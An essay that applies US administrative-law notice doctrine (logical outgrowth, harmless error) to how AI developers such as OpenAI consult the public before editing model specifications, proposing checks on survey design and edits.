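For its 2025 survey, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because they related to the Model Spec and people might reasonably want different behaviour in response to them.

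Participants ranked four answers to each prompt. OpenAI generated three of them to cover a range of realistic opinions about how to respond, and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o. Participants also scored grading criteria that OpenAI had written, and they added their own.

The four answers to any single prompt work rather like the five sleeper-berth options. They show people what the developer might want the model to do, in enough detail for them to prefer one to another. If OpenAI had adopted only a rule about that kind of prompt, and the rule had stayed within the range of the four answers, participants would have had decent notice of it.

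OpenAI wanted general rules, which are hard to derive from rankings of specific answers. Someone who ranks four answers to a question about a miracle cure might be expressing a view about health, pseudoscience in general, or rudeness, and each would support a different edit to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that deciding whether reactions to one conversation support a broader update "is not an exact science". Participants neither reviewed the Spec nor saw the final proposals, so they had little chance to object if OpenAI drew the wrong rule from their answers.

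Section 553 allows a description of the issues in place of a draft text, so a consultation without a draft could still meet this standard. A developer could tell participants that it will use their rankings to revise its rules on pseudoscience, and briefly explain what those rules now require. The rankings would then be answers to a question about rules. Without that explanation, participants might think they were only helping to train a more agreeable chatbot.

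OpenAI also noted that participants judged behaviours in isolation. They could rank answers to a request for erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model. So the survey gives poor notice of edits that decide how to weigh such concerns against each other.

OpenAI's earlier pilot studies may have come closer to showing people draft rules. It described participants as "each reviewing model behavior, proposed rules and sharing their thoughts". This could mean that participants proposed rules themselves, or that they reviewed rules OpenAI had proposed. They saw something like a proposed rule only if the second reading is correct.

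The two records would therefore give notice of different edits. The following comparison applies the courts' reasoning by analogy and assumes that the developer makes the edit before adopting the text:

| Edit | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a rule that staff had planned to adopt | Good notice if people voted on the rule as a statement | Little notice, because people ranked answers and not rules |
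| Changing how the model answers one kind of request | Notice only if a statement was specific enough to cover it | Good notice if a prompt raised it and the new behaviour falls within the range of the four answers |
| Making one principle give way to another | Notice only if a statement described the conflict | Little notice, because people judged behaviours in isolation |
| Letting users switch a rule off | Notice only if a statement raised user control | Notice only if a prompt or answer raised user control |

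The table doesn't show that participants in these two consultations saw different selections of items, whereas everyone who opens the Federal Register can read the same notice. If only 30 of 1,000 participants saw a prompt about self-harm, the developer consulted 30 people about self-harm. The other 970 had no notice, even though the published dataset contains the prompt. A developer should therefore report how many people saw each item, and should not treat the total number of participants as the number it asked about any given edit.

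### Whether the rule rewards vagueness

These cases seem to give agencies a reason to propose everything they might conceivably do. The Department of Labor lost partly because it had described its plans narrowly, and the Department of Agriculture partly because it had listed the foods it was worried about. If the Department of Agriculture had written only that it was reconsidering sugar in every food the programme provides, people could easily have foreseen the removal of flavoured milk, but the public would have learned less from the notice.

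The drivers' association made a version of this complaint, arguing that the notice was too broad and that the agency had listed "virtually every option" and so had "really proposed nothing". The D.C. Circuit answered in a footnote that finding the eventual rule in the notice was not like looking for a needle in a haystack.

The specificity requirement is the usual answer to the concern that agencies will game the test. It rules out the crudest attempts, such as a notice announcing that the agency may change anything about sleeper berths, but it is less effective against a long list of specific options. The court accepted a list of five, introduced by an open-ended phrase, and did not suggest how many would be too many.

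Courts also don't always require agencies to list specific options. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the workplace-safety agency OSHA had proposed a limit on airborne lead and then adopted a limit half as high. According to the Department of Transportation, the majority found that OSHA had given enough warning by asking questions about the proposed limit, including whether it left an appropriate margin of safety. The judges merely remarked that OSHA would have served people better by listing two or more alternatives.

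The work that each option creates probably restrains agencies more. An agency has to disclose the data and reasoning behind what it adopts, and the trucking agency lost its 11-hour limit when it failed to. Fifty serious options would require a great deal of analysis. An AI developer has no such duty, so asking about more options adds little work. Its participants do have limited patience, and nobody in OpenAI's survey reviewed more than 20 prompts. But a developer can get around that with a single abstract question. Nearly everybody will agree that an AI should be honest, and the developer could then present almost any later edit about honesty as foreseeable.

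For AI consultations, it would help to make the specificity requirement stricter, so that a question gives notice of an edit only if opponents of the edit could have shown their opposition by answering differently from supporters. For example, an edit might let the model tell white lies to spare a user's feelings. Supporters and opponents might both agree that an AI should be honest, so asking whether it should be gives no notice of the edit. They would probably answer differently if asked to rank the model's possible responses to a request to judge a bad poem, where one response praised the poem. Outsiders could apply this check to any survey whose questions the developer has published.

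With that addition, the reply deals with most vague questions. A developer could still keep its options open by asking dozens of specific questions. This is a smaller problem, because the developer would have to collect answers to each one, and those answers might count against what it wanted to do.

### What to publish at the outset

Before recruiting anyone, a developer should write down which passages of its specification are open to change, what they currently require and how binding they are. For each passage, it should list the options it is seriously considering, including no change, and the main evidence that led it to consider them. It should promise that a subject is closed to change only if it is prepared to keep that promise for the whole release.

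In the pseudoscience example, the developer could tell participants that the specification has no clear instruction about false scientific claims. It could then ask whether the model should say plainly that a claim is false, set out the evidence and let the user decide, or correct the user only when asked. It could also ask whether users should be able to switch the rule off. The developer's staff might not have thought to ask this, but if they had, and people had answered, the amendment a year later would have had some connection to the consultation record.

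Few participants would read all of this. A sensible compromise would be to show everyone a short statement of what the developer is deciding, like the plain-language summary that agencies must now post with a proposal, and let them open the full document if they want it. The short statement has to name the choices people would care about most, or it will mislead them as the Department of Labor's preamble did.

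Some developers will worry that publishing the questions in advance would bias the answers or help organised groups flood the survey. They could instead give a dated copy to an outside body and publish it when the survey closes, with the exact instructions, every question and answer choice, and the number of people who saw each one. The date matters because a developer that describes the scope of its consultation only after seeing the results or drafting an edit can always describe it broadly enough to include the edit.

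## Comparing the edit with what was asked

A developer that has a dated record of its questions can compare a finished edit with them and ask whether participants should have anticipated the change. US courts have made this comparison for regulations since 1974. They have never reduced it to a formula, so the test is easiest to learn from pairs of similar changes, one lawful and one not.

### How the wording settled

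In July 1973 the EPA proposed a plan to cut pollution from cars in Boston. It would have banned street parking in the centre at rush hour, added a $5 surcharge to off-street parking, and used stickers to keep each car off the roads one day in five. After two days of hearings and sharp criticism, the EPA dropped the stickers and the surcharge. Instead it froze the number of parking spaces in parts of the region and cut the number available in the centre during the morning rush.

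The opinion in *South Terminal Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, on OpenJurist, called these changes substantial but "in character with the original scheme". EPA had mentioned cutting parking spaces as an alternative and had warned that the final plan might differ in important ways. EPA did not win on every issue. Some of its estimates rested on a single day's reading from one monitor, and the court ordered a public hearing on its calculations within ninety days, according to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *South Terminal Corp. v. EPA* (1974).

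The judges described the plan as a logical outgrowth "of the hearing and related procedures", which gave EPA some credit for ideas that others had raised, such as the governor's call for a parking freeze. The same court, the First Circuit, framed the question slightly differently in *BASF Wyandotte Corp. v. Costle* (1979), asking whether commenters had had "a fair opportunity to present their views" on the final plan, or whether a second round of comment would be their first chance to offer new criticisms that might persuade the agency.

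The test, as courts now word it, compares the final rule with what the agency itself proposed. In *International Union, United Mine Workers of America v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2005), the D.C. Circuit said that a final rule is a logical outgrowth only if interested people "should have anticipated" that the change was possible, and so should have commented on it at the time. Other people's comments can still help an agency defend a rule, but they are rarely enough, and they were not enough for EPA in *Shell Oil*. This narrower comparison suits AI consultations better than the original one because people answering a survey seldom see each other's suggestions.

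Courts consider the three purposes of notice when making the comparison. In *Small Refiner* (reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter, 1983), Wald weighed those purposes against the public interest in getting rules finished. She also said that people must have been able to anticipate the change, and that a rule that makes sense in hindsight may still fail the test.

### Reversing a proposal

According to SCOTUSblog, the home care aide Evelyn Coke worked for one company for over twenty years without overtime pay or minimum-wage protection, because a 1975 Department of Labor regulation exempted domestic workers employed by outside firms. The Department's 1974 proposal would have done nearly the opposite, keeping the protection for workers whose employers the wage law already covered. Once the Department withdrew that proposal, all the aides were exempt. The Supreme Court unanimously held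 the regulation enforceable in *Long Island Care at Home, Ltd. v. Coke* (2007). On the question of notice, Justice Breyer reasoned that people should expect that an agency might withdraw a rule it has only proposed.

EPA had tried something similar a few years earlier and lost. Large polluters need a permit that requires them to monitor their emissions. When EPA ruled on two permits in 2000, it read its regulations as letting state officials demand more monitoring if a permit required some but not enough. Two years later it proposed to delete a few words from the regulations to make this reading explicit. Commenters objected that case-by-case reviews would waste time and money. EPA then left the text unchanged and announced the opposite reading, under which a state could not add monitoring to a permit that already required some periodic monitoring.

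The D.C. Circuit struck this down in *Environmental Integrity Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005). The court objected that EPA had adopted the inverse of its proposal, when a reasonable commenter must be able to trust what an agency says is open for consideration. It had no objection to EPA leaving the text unchanged. EPA pointed out that its proposal had mentioned the other reading, though only to reject it. The court replied that, by this reasoning, an agency could reject innumerable alternatives in a long notice and then adopt whichever it liked.

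The two cases can barely be reconciled. Withdrawing the proposal was enough to produce the final result in Coke's case, but in the permit case it would have left EPA's 2000 reading in place, and EPA needed a further step to reverse it. Part of the permit decision is also no longer sound, because the court relied on a theory the Supreme Court later rejected in *Perez* when it required notice for a new interpretation. Empire Health Foundation asked the Supreme Court to settle whether either side of a two-way choice is always a logical outgrowth, but the Court declined to hear the case in July 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Empire Health Foundation v. Becerra*.

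An AI developer's freedom to change a rule after consulting the public depends a lot on whether it asked about the rule's substance or only its wording. Suppose a developer has always read "be honest" as forbidding white lies. It tells participants that it plans to say so explicitly and asks whether a draft sentence is clear. Afterwards it keeps the old text but tells the people who grade the model's answers that white lies are fine. Participants had no reason to defend the ban, so this looks like the permit case, even though the specification's text hasn't changed. If the developer had asked whether the model should tell white lies, people on both sides would have known what was at stake, and the developer could fairly have chosen either answer.

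Adopting only part of a proposal is usually easier to defend. In *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (1994), as the Department of Transportation describes it, the railroad regulator proposed to cover every aspect of safety for people working on railroad bridges, but asked in its notice whether it should leave some aspects to OSHA. It then did so, and the court thought it took "no great leap of logic or imagination" to foresee a partial rule.

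That reasoning is weaker when the parts of a proposal balance each other. A developer might ask the public about relaxing the rules on sexual content for adults while adding stricter age checks. Many people might accept the first change only because of the second. If the developer adopted only the relaxed rules, every word of the edit would have been in the proposal, but participants would never have been asked about that change on its own.

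### Changing a number

*United Steelworkers*, the case about lead in workplace air, is the usual example of a big change that passed the test. OSHA proposed a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic metre and adopted 50. According to the Department of Transportation, most of the judges thought employers should have expected a lower figure because of what OSHA had already said. OSHA had asked whether to consider harm too slight to produce symptoms, and whether to protect workers who were unusually sensitive to lead. It had cited evidence that these workers needed especially low blood lead levels, and said it believed the law required it to protect them. When it announced the public hearing, it added that comments had shown 100 to be inadequate.

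A long dissent called the majority's defence "wholly illogical". OSHA had never said it was considering 50, and it conceded that nobody had submitted evidence on whether employers could afford to comply at that level. The two sides had disputed everything else and filed thousands of pages, so the dissent took their silence about 50 as the best evidence that nobody had expected it.

The dissent's argument has some merit, because what people argue about is a fair indication of what they think is at stake. Employers could tell from OSHA's questions which way the limit might move, but not how far. The majority did not have to decide whether a limit of 10 would also have passed the test.

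In the *United Mine Workers* case, the agency's final rule set a maximum air speed after its proposal had given reasons against one. The Mine Safety and Health Administration proposed in 2003 to let coal mines ventilate working areas with air from the tunnels that carry conveyor belts. Its draft required the air to move at no less than 300 feet per minute at certain points. The draft left out an existing restriction on high speeds because, the agency explained, research had found that faster air cools developing fires and dilutes dangerous gases. The final rule capped the speed in the belt tunnels at 500 feet per minute unless the mine's ventilation plan allowed more.

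The D.C. Circuit struck down the cap. Some people at the hearings had asked for a maximum, but nobody had suggested 500 feet per minute, and an advisory committee had discussed only maximums of 1,200 or more. More importantly, the agency had said publicly that a cap could be dangerous, so a mining company that believed this had no reason to send in evidence against one.

An AI developer could face the same two situations over long conversations. It might propose that the model suggest a break after two hours, and ask whether this is soon enough for people prone to becoming dependent on the model. Participants could then foresee that the developer might choose one hour instead. If the developer had said it would not limit conversations, because cutting off a distressed person could do harm, participants could not have foreseen any limit, even a generous one.

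People may be unable to foresee when a limit will take effect, even if they could foresee the limit itself. In August 1982 EPA proposed to let small refineries put 2.50 grams of lead in each gallon of leaded gasoline, and asked whether a figure "such as 2.15" might be better. In October it set an interim limit of 1.90, with two days' notice. EPA argued that 1.90 fell within the range it had announced. Wald rejected this argument in an opinion published in the Environmental Law Reporter, noting that EPA had promised refiners enough time to build any new equipment they needed and had never hinted that a strict limit might apply at once.

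Agencies can sometimes avoid a dispute about the number by disclosing how they will calculate it. EPA based the final limits in *BASF Wyandotte* on data from nine pesticide plants. It had already published its method and described seven of the plants, which supplied about 82% of the data points. The First Circuit thought that, in that case, letting people comment on how EPA would collect and use data was far more important than letting them comment on the data themselves. A developer could likewise tell participants that it would use tests of when users become distressed to set the time for a break, and describe those tests. Even if the result surprised participants, they would have had a chance to criticise the method.

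### Choosing an option or closing a loophole

*Brennan v. Dickson* (2022) concerned a rule that drones must broadcast identifying information, including the altitude of the operator's control station. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had proposed to measure altitude by air pressure and asked whether the message should also include a GPS measurement. It then required only GPS. According to the Department of Transportation, the judges found "no surprise" in this. Others had already commented on GPS accuracy, and the judges could not see how requiring one measurement instead of two could harm anyone.

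People who persuade an agency that its proposed scheme is flawed should expect the agency to replace it, perhaps with something they like even less. In *BASF Wyandotte*, EPA had sorted makers of organic pesticides into three groups with different pollution limits. The companies argued that the groups were inconsistent and hard to tell apart, and asked for more of them. EPA agreed with the criticism but merged the three groups into one. The First Circuit held that the companies had "misread the regulatory waters" and could not complain. One of them, Monsanto, had even written that EPA needed finer groups if it kept using groups at all.

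A survey could produce the same result. Participants might complain that a specification treats abortion, immigration and gun control differently for no good reason, hoping for more careful rules on each. The developer might then replace all of them with one short rule for political questions. Under the reasoning in *BASF Wyandotte*, the developer would not need to consult again.

In *Small Refiner*, EPA closed two loopholes in its definition of a small refinery, but the court upheld only one of the changes. EPA had proposed to call a refinery small if it had produced no more than 10,000 barrels a day in the latest quarter and did not belong to a large refiner. It asked how to stop small refineries from using the new definition to expand their production of leaded gasoline. Many commenters pointed out that a slightly larger refinery could cut production to qualify. EPA therefore required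 a refinery to have stayed within the limit in every quarter since July 1981, and Wald upheld this requirement.

EPA also excluded any refinery that a large refiner had owned since that date. The idea came from a single comment by Asamera Oil, which pointed out that large refiners might sell small plants so that the buyers could use more lead. Wald struck down this change. Large refiners could have done the same under the old definition, so someone thinking about the effects of the new one had little reason to consider it. Wald called the connection between EPA's question and this rule "simply too tenuous" (Environmental Law Reporter).

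This contrast is useful to AI developers, because they are bound to find loopholes after a consultation. Suppose participants are told that the model will discuss drug doses with users who say they are nurses, and are asked how to prevent abuse of the exception. They could foresee a rule that has the model ask a follow-up question to check the user's knowledge, but not one that stops it from discussing doses with pharmacists, even if staff had good reasons for that rule.

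The change in wording in *Daimler Trucks v. EPA* (2013) was far smaller. EPA lets truck makers that cannot meet an emission standard pay a penalty under certain conditions. One condition was that "substantial work will be required" to meet the standard. In 2012 EPA proposed changing how it calculated the penalty but did not mention this condition. In the final rule, it changed the phrase to "substantial work is required" and called the edit a clarification.

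Under the new tense, EPA would count all the work needed to get from the old standard to the new one, regardless of when it set the penalty. A truck maker might therefore qualify even if the industry had already done most of the work. According to the Department of Transportation, the court held that the change went beyond clarification and that EPA had given no sign it was considering such a change. A developer that changed "the model will have warned the user" to "the model will warn the user" could face the same problem, because the new wording would let the model act before giving any warning.

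### Foreseeable edits can still be important

The logical-outgrowth test measures whether people could have foreseen a change, not how much the change matters to them. OSHA won after halving a limit that affected whole industries, while EPA lost after changing the tense of one verb. A material change is one that matters to the people affected, whether or not they could have foreseen it.

The developer in the pseudoscience example could make all four kinds of edit. Suppose its staff had drafted a rule that the model should say plainly when a claim is false, as most participants wanted, and then changed the draft before adopting it:

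| | Matters a good deal to participants | Hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| **They should have anticipated it** | The model corrects false claims only when the user asks | The model may say "untrue" as well as "false" |
| **They had no reason to anticipate it** | The model reports users who repeat false medical claims to the company running the app | The model puts its correction in a separate paragraph |

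The edits on the right don't justify a new survey, but the one about reporting users clearly does. The edit at the top left, which has the model correct people only when asked, is the hard case. The developer had listed that option, so participants knew it might be chosen. Under the logical-outgrowth test, the developer can adopt it without asking again, even though most participants wanted the opposite.

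That result is sensible for an agency, which need not follow the majority and would probably get the same comments in a second round. But when an AI developer says the public shaped its specification, it is claiming that the public had influence as well as a chance to speak. If it rejects a popular answer, asking the same question again will not fix the problem, which is what it did with the answers. It should say openly that it departed from them and explain why.

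The test can also be too strict about edits that hardly matter. Nobody who answered questions about pseudoscience could have foreseen a rule about paragraphs, so the test, read literally, would require a new notice. Courts avoid most such results by overlooking errors that did no harm. A developer that adopted the test without this exception would have to consult the public again even about changes to layout.

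The size of an edit, which software can measure by counting changed words, is an unreliable guide to either question. The verb in *Daimler Trucks* shows that a small edit can matter, and in the permit case EPA reversed its position without changing the regulation's text. Size is slightly more useful when the edit is large, because a long new passage is more likely to contain something that nobody was asked about.

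The tension between foreseeability and importance also makes *Brennan* hard to apply unchanged. The FAA favoured one measurement, asked about adding another, and then adopted only the second. A developer could follow the same steps by favouring showing a helpline number to users who mention suicide, asking whether the model should also contact a relative, and then having the model contact the relative without showing the number. Many people who would accept contacting a relative in addition to showing the number might object to doing it instead, and the developer would have little idea how many.

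### Objections to the test

The test's wording doesn't help lawyers much in predicting whether a change will pass. Wald admitted that the courts' formulas "more rephrase than answer" the question of how much notice is enough. The First Circuit said that the question always needs case-by-case consideration, and the Department of Transportation warns its staff that its memorandum is only a starting point for research. In *United Steelworkers*, judges who had read the same notice disagreed about whether a halved limit was foreseeable or whether calling it foreseeable was absurd.

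The decisions are more consistent than this suggests. Agencies tend to lose when they told people that something would not change, as with the labor certifications in *Kooritzky*, the air-speed cap and the lead time for refiners, and to win when they asked about the very thing they later changed, as with the drones and the railroad bridges. The results are hardest to predict when an agency asked a broad question and then adopted something fairly specific. These cases were picked for discussion in a government memorandum and later court opinions, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often challenges succeed.

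Uncertainty also harms an agency more than it would harm a developer. An agency may learn that its notice was inadequate years after companies have spent money complying with the rule. A developer that is unsure can go back and ask a few hundred people, and no court will make it restore the old text. The greater danger for a developer is that a vague test is easy to pass when the developer judges its own edits. It would be safer to fix a few simple rules in advance. An edit passes if the record lists it as an option that participants were free to choose, and fails if the developer told them the subject was closed. Somebody outside the company should decide anything in between.

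The law professors Jack Beermann and Gary Lawson have raised a more basic objection, that the doctrine goes beyond the text of the statute. The text gives them considerable support, since Section 553 accepts a description of the issues as notice and never mentions re-notice. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to impose procedures on agencies beyond those Congress had required. One could conclude that an agency gives enough notice by naming the subject.

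The usual reply is that notice would be worthless if an agency could propose one rule and adopt an unrelated one. The D.C. Circuit repeated this in *Brennan*, and the Supreme Court also seems to accept the general idea. In *Coke*, it described the object of the notice requirement as "fair notice" and asked whether the result had been reasonably foreseeable. But the agency won, so the justices did not have to decide whether an unforeseeable rule would have been unlawful.

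The two positions may differ less in practice than they seem to. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, has asked whether the notice fairly told people about the "subjects and issues" of the rulemaking, which stays closer to the statute. An agency that said nothing about a subject would fail under either version.

An AI developer can use the logical-outgrowth test even if Beermann and Lawson are right about the law. Their argument suggests a looser alternative, under which an edit would need no new consultation if it fell within a subject the developer had announced. This would be simpler to apply but far too generous for most surveys, because the developer would only have to name a broad subject such as honesty.

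### Whose foresight should count

The courts' standard is objective, and judges often have in mind companies with lawyers. In *Small Refiner*, for example, Wald wrote that once the trade group knew EPA was looking for loopholes, it should have taken reasonable steps to find out more, and that a letter to the agency should have been enough. She added that the group almost certainly knew about the production rule anyway, since its attorney had been at the public hearing where another company proposed it.

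There are limits to what even companies are expected to notice. EPA argued that Simmons, a refiner, should have known about the ownership rule because an oil-industry newsletter had discussed Asamera's comment. The court still found the notice inadequate. It said in a footnote, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter, that people do not have to search the record for "tiny clues" about an agency's plans.

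Coke's case is more awkward if foresight means that real people foresaw the change, because few home care aides can have been reading the Federal Register in 1974. The law treats a published notice as enough for all of them, partly in the hope that unions and other organisations will read it and speak up. This fiction is workable because such organisations do exist and watch for proposals that affect their members.

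A public survey has no such watchdogs. Participants see a handful of items, answer alone, and usually can't ask the developer what it is planning. Most won't know what the specification already says. When asked "how should the model handle personal information?", a professional may guess that the developer is thinking about letting the model store data between conversations, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may think only of passwords. Holding the recipe user to the professional's foresight would let developers rely on expertise that their participants never had.

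Asking what each participant actually foresaw would be equally unhelpful, because some people skim the questions and almost nothing would count as foreseeable. A reasonable middle course is to ask what an attentive person with no special knowledge would have foreseen after seeing only what participants saw. That person has no duty to write letters of inquiry and has read the specification only if the developer provided it. If some participants saw different items from others, the developer should make the comparison separately for each group.

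Staff already know which edit they want and why, which makes it hard for them to imagine such a person or to follow Wald's insistence on judging foreseeability in advance. A developer could instead recruit people who had not taken part, show them the original instructions and questions, and ask which of ten possible edits the questions had covered. One of the ten would be the real edit, and the others would range from likely to far-fetched. If hardly anyone picked the real edit, or they picked it no more often than the far-fetched ones, the old consultation would give it little support.

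That last question should ask which edits the developer's questions had covered, because the test is about what the developer told people. If it asked which edits people expected the developer to make, cynics would tick almost everything because they think companies do what they like, and their distrust would count as evidence of good notice.

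## Weighing what people said and what they would have said

An edit can fail the logical-outgrowth test even if no participant would have minded it, and pass even if most of them opposed it. A developer therefore also needs to find out whether the people it left out could have told it anything useful, and whether the edit goes against the answers it already has. Courts have dealt with the first question at length but have had less reason to consider the second, because comments on a regulation are not votes.

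### Whether new comments could have made a difference

In *BASF Wyandotte*, the First Circuit asked whether a second round of comment would bring "new and different criticisms which the Agency might find convincing". Repeating an old complaint doesn't count. But "might" is a low standard, since a challenger doesn't have to show that the agency would probably have changed its mind.

One of the Department of Transportation's conditions for a logical outgrowth is that a new round of comment would not produce new criticisms. Courts also use this test to decide whether a mistake did any harm. The *Steelworkers* majority did so when employers said that, with better notice, they would have studied whether they could meet the lead limit without relying on respirators. The majority was not persuaded that a new round would have produced new criticisms.

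Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts reviewing an agency's action to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", which means a court should not set aside a regulation over a harmless mistake. If the agency failed to give notice, the mistake is prejudicial when the people left out had something to say that might have changed the result.

### Who has to show the harm

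The U.S. Supreme Court's *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) concerned two veterans who had claimed disability benefits. The Department of Veterans Affairs told one of them, Woodrow Sanders, who was nearly blind in one eye, what evidence he still needed, but not which part he had to supply and which part the Department would look for. A lower court presumed that such errors were harmful unless the Department could show otherwise.

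The justices rejected that presumption. A person challenging an agency's decision normally has to show that the error caused harm, partly because that person can usually explain the harm at least as well as the agency can. Sanders had first claimed benefits in the 1940s and never said what he would have done differently with a better letter, so he lost. The Court added that showing harm was not "a particularly onerous requirement", because the circumstances often make it obvious. The other veteran, Patricia Simmons, had received only general information and nothing about how to show that her hearing had got worse. The justices sent her case back to be reconsidered. They also said that courts may consider how an error affects the perceived fairness of the proceedings, as well as the chance of a different result.

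These decisions concerned individual benefits. The D.C. Circuit has been much stricter with agencies that skip public comment on a rule altogether. Its decision in *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative of Florida v. Veneman* (2002) concerned a programme that gave farmers sugar from government stocks if they destroyed part of their crop. In January 2001 the Department of Agriculture told the industry that it would not run the programme that year without notice and comment, but in August it announced the programme in a press release.

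Cane growers sued because they expected the programme to push prices down. The government replied that skipping notice and comment had been harmless, because the growers had already made their arguments in informal meetings and had won some changes. The court held that a complete failure to give notice and take comments is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. The judges wrote that section 553 "would be a dead letter" if growers had to prove that their comments would have altered the rule. The growers did have new arguments, including that the Department should have committed to releasing the sugar gradually.

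Justice Souter, dissenting in *Sanders*, cited an earlier decision that took the same approach as support for putting the burden of proof on the agency in some cases. The majority left some room for this, accepting that courts may learn from experience which kinds of error usually do harm. A rule that fails the logical-outgrowth test is an intermediate case, because the agency published a notice, but the notice did not cover what the agency finally adopted.

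In the D.C. Circuit's *Allina Health Services v. Kathleen Sebelius* (2014), hospitals with many poor patients challenged a 2004 change in how Medicare calculated their extra payments. The court agreed that the change was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal and threw it out. According to Epstein Becker Green's *D.C. Circuit Requires Greater Disclosure of Changes in Medicare Regulations*, the Medicare statute barred the government from arguing that the error was harmless. The Washington Legal Foundation's *DC Circuit Shuts Down Another Federal Regulatory Switcheroo* (2014) quotes the court as calling deficient notice a "fundamental flaw" that almost always requires a court to annul the rule.

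The Clean Air Act is at the other extreme. Its test for procedural errors, quoted in an opinion on FindLaw, requires a "substantial likelihood that the rule would have been significantly changed" without them. In *Small Refiner*, EPA added some information to the record too late for people to comment on it properly. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the challengers lost on this point because they had not shown that earlier disclosure would probably have changed the rule.

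The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) returned to harmless error in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The Food and Drug Administration had told e-cigarette makers that their plans for keeping products away from children would be "critical" to their applications, and then refused to consider the plans. The agency argued that its refusal made no difference because it had since rejected other companies over nearly identical plans.

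*Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) traces the difficulty to a 1943 decision under which courts can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. Courts therefore usually send a flawed decision back without guessing what the agency would otherwise have done. In the e-cigarette case, the justices said that sending a decision back is pointless when the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the outcome, but they left the FDA's own argument to the lower court.

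The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley would like courts to be fairly forgiving. In *A Small Step to a Better APA*, published in Notice & Comment, he argues that this would not make agencies careless, because they would still fear lawsuits and want to keep their credibility. That is plausible for agencies, but an AI developer has only its credibility to protect and no lawsuit to fear over a missed consultation, so a forgiving rule might make it more careless.

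### Estimating objections that nobody could make

The developer should have to show that the edit didn't harm survey participants, rather than participants having to prove that it did. Participants probably don't know about the edit, can't see the developer's reasons for it, and have no lawyer. In *Sanders*, the Supreme Court put the burden on challengers because they can usually explain the harm best. Here the developer is in the better position, since it has the old answers and can ask for new ones. Putting the burden on the developer departs from *Sanders* but is consistent with part of its reasoning.

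The justices also worried about making an agency prove that no helpful evidence exists anywhere. A developer can avoid this problem fairly easily by showing the old and new passages to a small new sample and asking what could go wrong with the change. If one person in 20 would raise a particular objection, a random sample of 60 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one such person. If only one in 100 would raise it, the developer needs about 300 people for the same chance.

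Whether an objection is new and sound matters more than how many people raise it. Suppose a developer wants its model to stop naming common side effects when users ask about a medicine, because long lists frighten people. Of 60 people asked, 59 might approve and one might point out that some patients will mistake a dangerous reaction for an ordinary illness. If nobody had raised this before and staff have no ready answer, the lack of notice did some harm. But a random sample of 60 might include nobody who takes the medicine, so for edits that mainly affect a small group, the developer should recruit members of that group.

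Someone outside the drafting team should decide whether an objection might have changed the result, because staff who have settled on an edit tend to find every objection unconvincing. In the dispute over smoking on aircraft, the agency doubted that comments would add anything, but the court did not let it skip them for that reason. A developer's confidence in its own edit deserves no more weight than the agency's doubt did.

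Having a language model imagine the objections would be cheaper still, but its failure to find an objection is poor evidence that there isn't one. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI reported, a researcher reviewing one conversation worked out that participants would want the model to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, which OpenAI's automated method for proposing changes had missed. A language model may well suggest objections that 60 people don't think of, and a developer should use those too.

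Asking 60 people is already a consultation to some extent, so the developer has not entirely avoided one. But the small sample helps separate edits that draw no new complaints from those that need proper discussion. If it turns up a serious new objection, the developer should not treat those 60 conversations as the discussion, just as the Department of Agriculture could not rely on its informal meetings.

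### Comments as information, answers as authority

A developer might instead give people their chance to speak and then do the opposite of what most of them wanted. An agency may do this. It has to take account of the major comments when it explains its rule, but it can reject all of them if it gives adequate reasons. In the flavoured-milk case, few commenters had asked for the change, but the court objected to the notice, not to how few had asked. Congress delegated the decision to the agency, and comments help the agency make it well.

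Comments also have some democratic purpose. The Department of Transportation's memorandum quotes the D.C. Circuit as saying that Congress wanted to bring back public participation after giving power to "unrepresentative agencies". This gives people a right to be heard, but the agency still decides.

A developer doesn't need the public's permission to write its specification either. If it consults only to learn something, it can treat the answers as information, much as an agency can. OpenAI seems to want more. It began its account of the 2025 survey by saying that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, and it called increasing the legitimacy of its decisions a key goal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such consultation as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". These statements give the answers some authority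 of their own. A publicly derived specification has that authority only if its text bears some relation to what people answered.

### A contradiction check

In a hypothetical vote on the rule on pseudoscience, 1,000 people choose between two options. Option A has the model plainly label a false medical claim as false, while option B has it present the evidence and let the user decide. Option A wins 700 to 300. The developer adopts it and announces that the public shaped the rule, then switches to option B eight months later.

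The switch to B passes every test discussed so far. B was one of only two options, so participants should have anticipated it. The lack of a second round also seems harmless, because supporters of A had already had a chance to argue against B. Amending an adopted passage would normally require a new consultation, but the suggested exception for a fresh record that covers the edit appears to apply. The developer could therefore justify not consulting again by citing a survey in which 70% of people opposed the change.

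A contradiction check would prevent this. Before relying on an old consultation to support an edit, the developer would find the questions that supporters and opponents of the edit would have answered differently, and see which side most people took. If most took the opposing side, the developer could drop the edit or consult the public again. It could also make the edit anyway, publish the old result, explain why it departed from that result, and stop describing the passage as publicly derived.

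Asking again is worthwhile only if something has changed, such as the evidence, what the model can do, or the options. In the example, if staff simply came to prefer B, the honest course would be for the company to adopt B as its own decision.

### Where the check is hard to apply

Opinion is often too divided for an edit to contradict it. If 1,000 people had favored A by 52% to 48%, the margin of error would be about three points either way, so B would not clearly contradict their views, and the result would give A little authority. A small sample causes the same problem. If 21 out of 30 people had chosen A, that would still be 70%, but support in the wider population could plausibly be anything from just over half to more than 80%.

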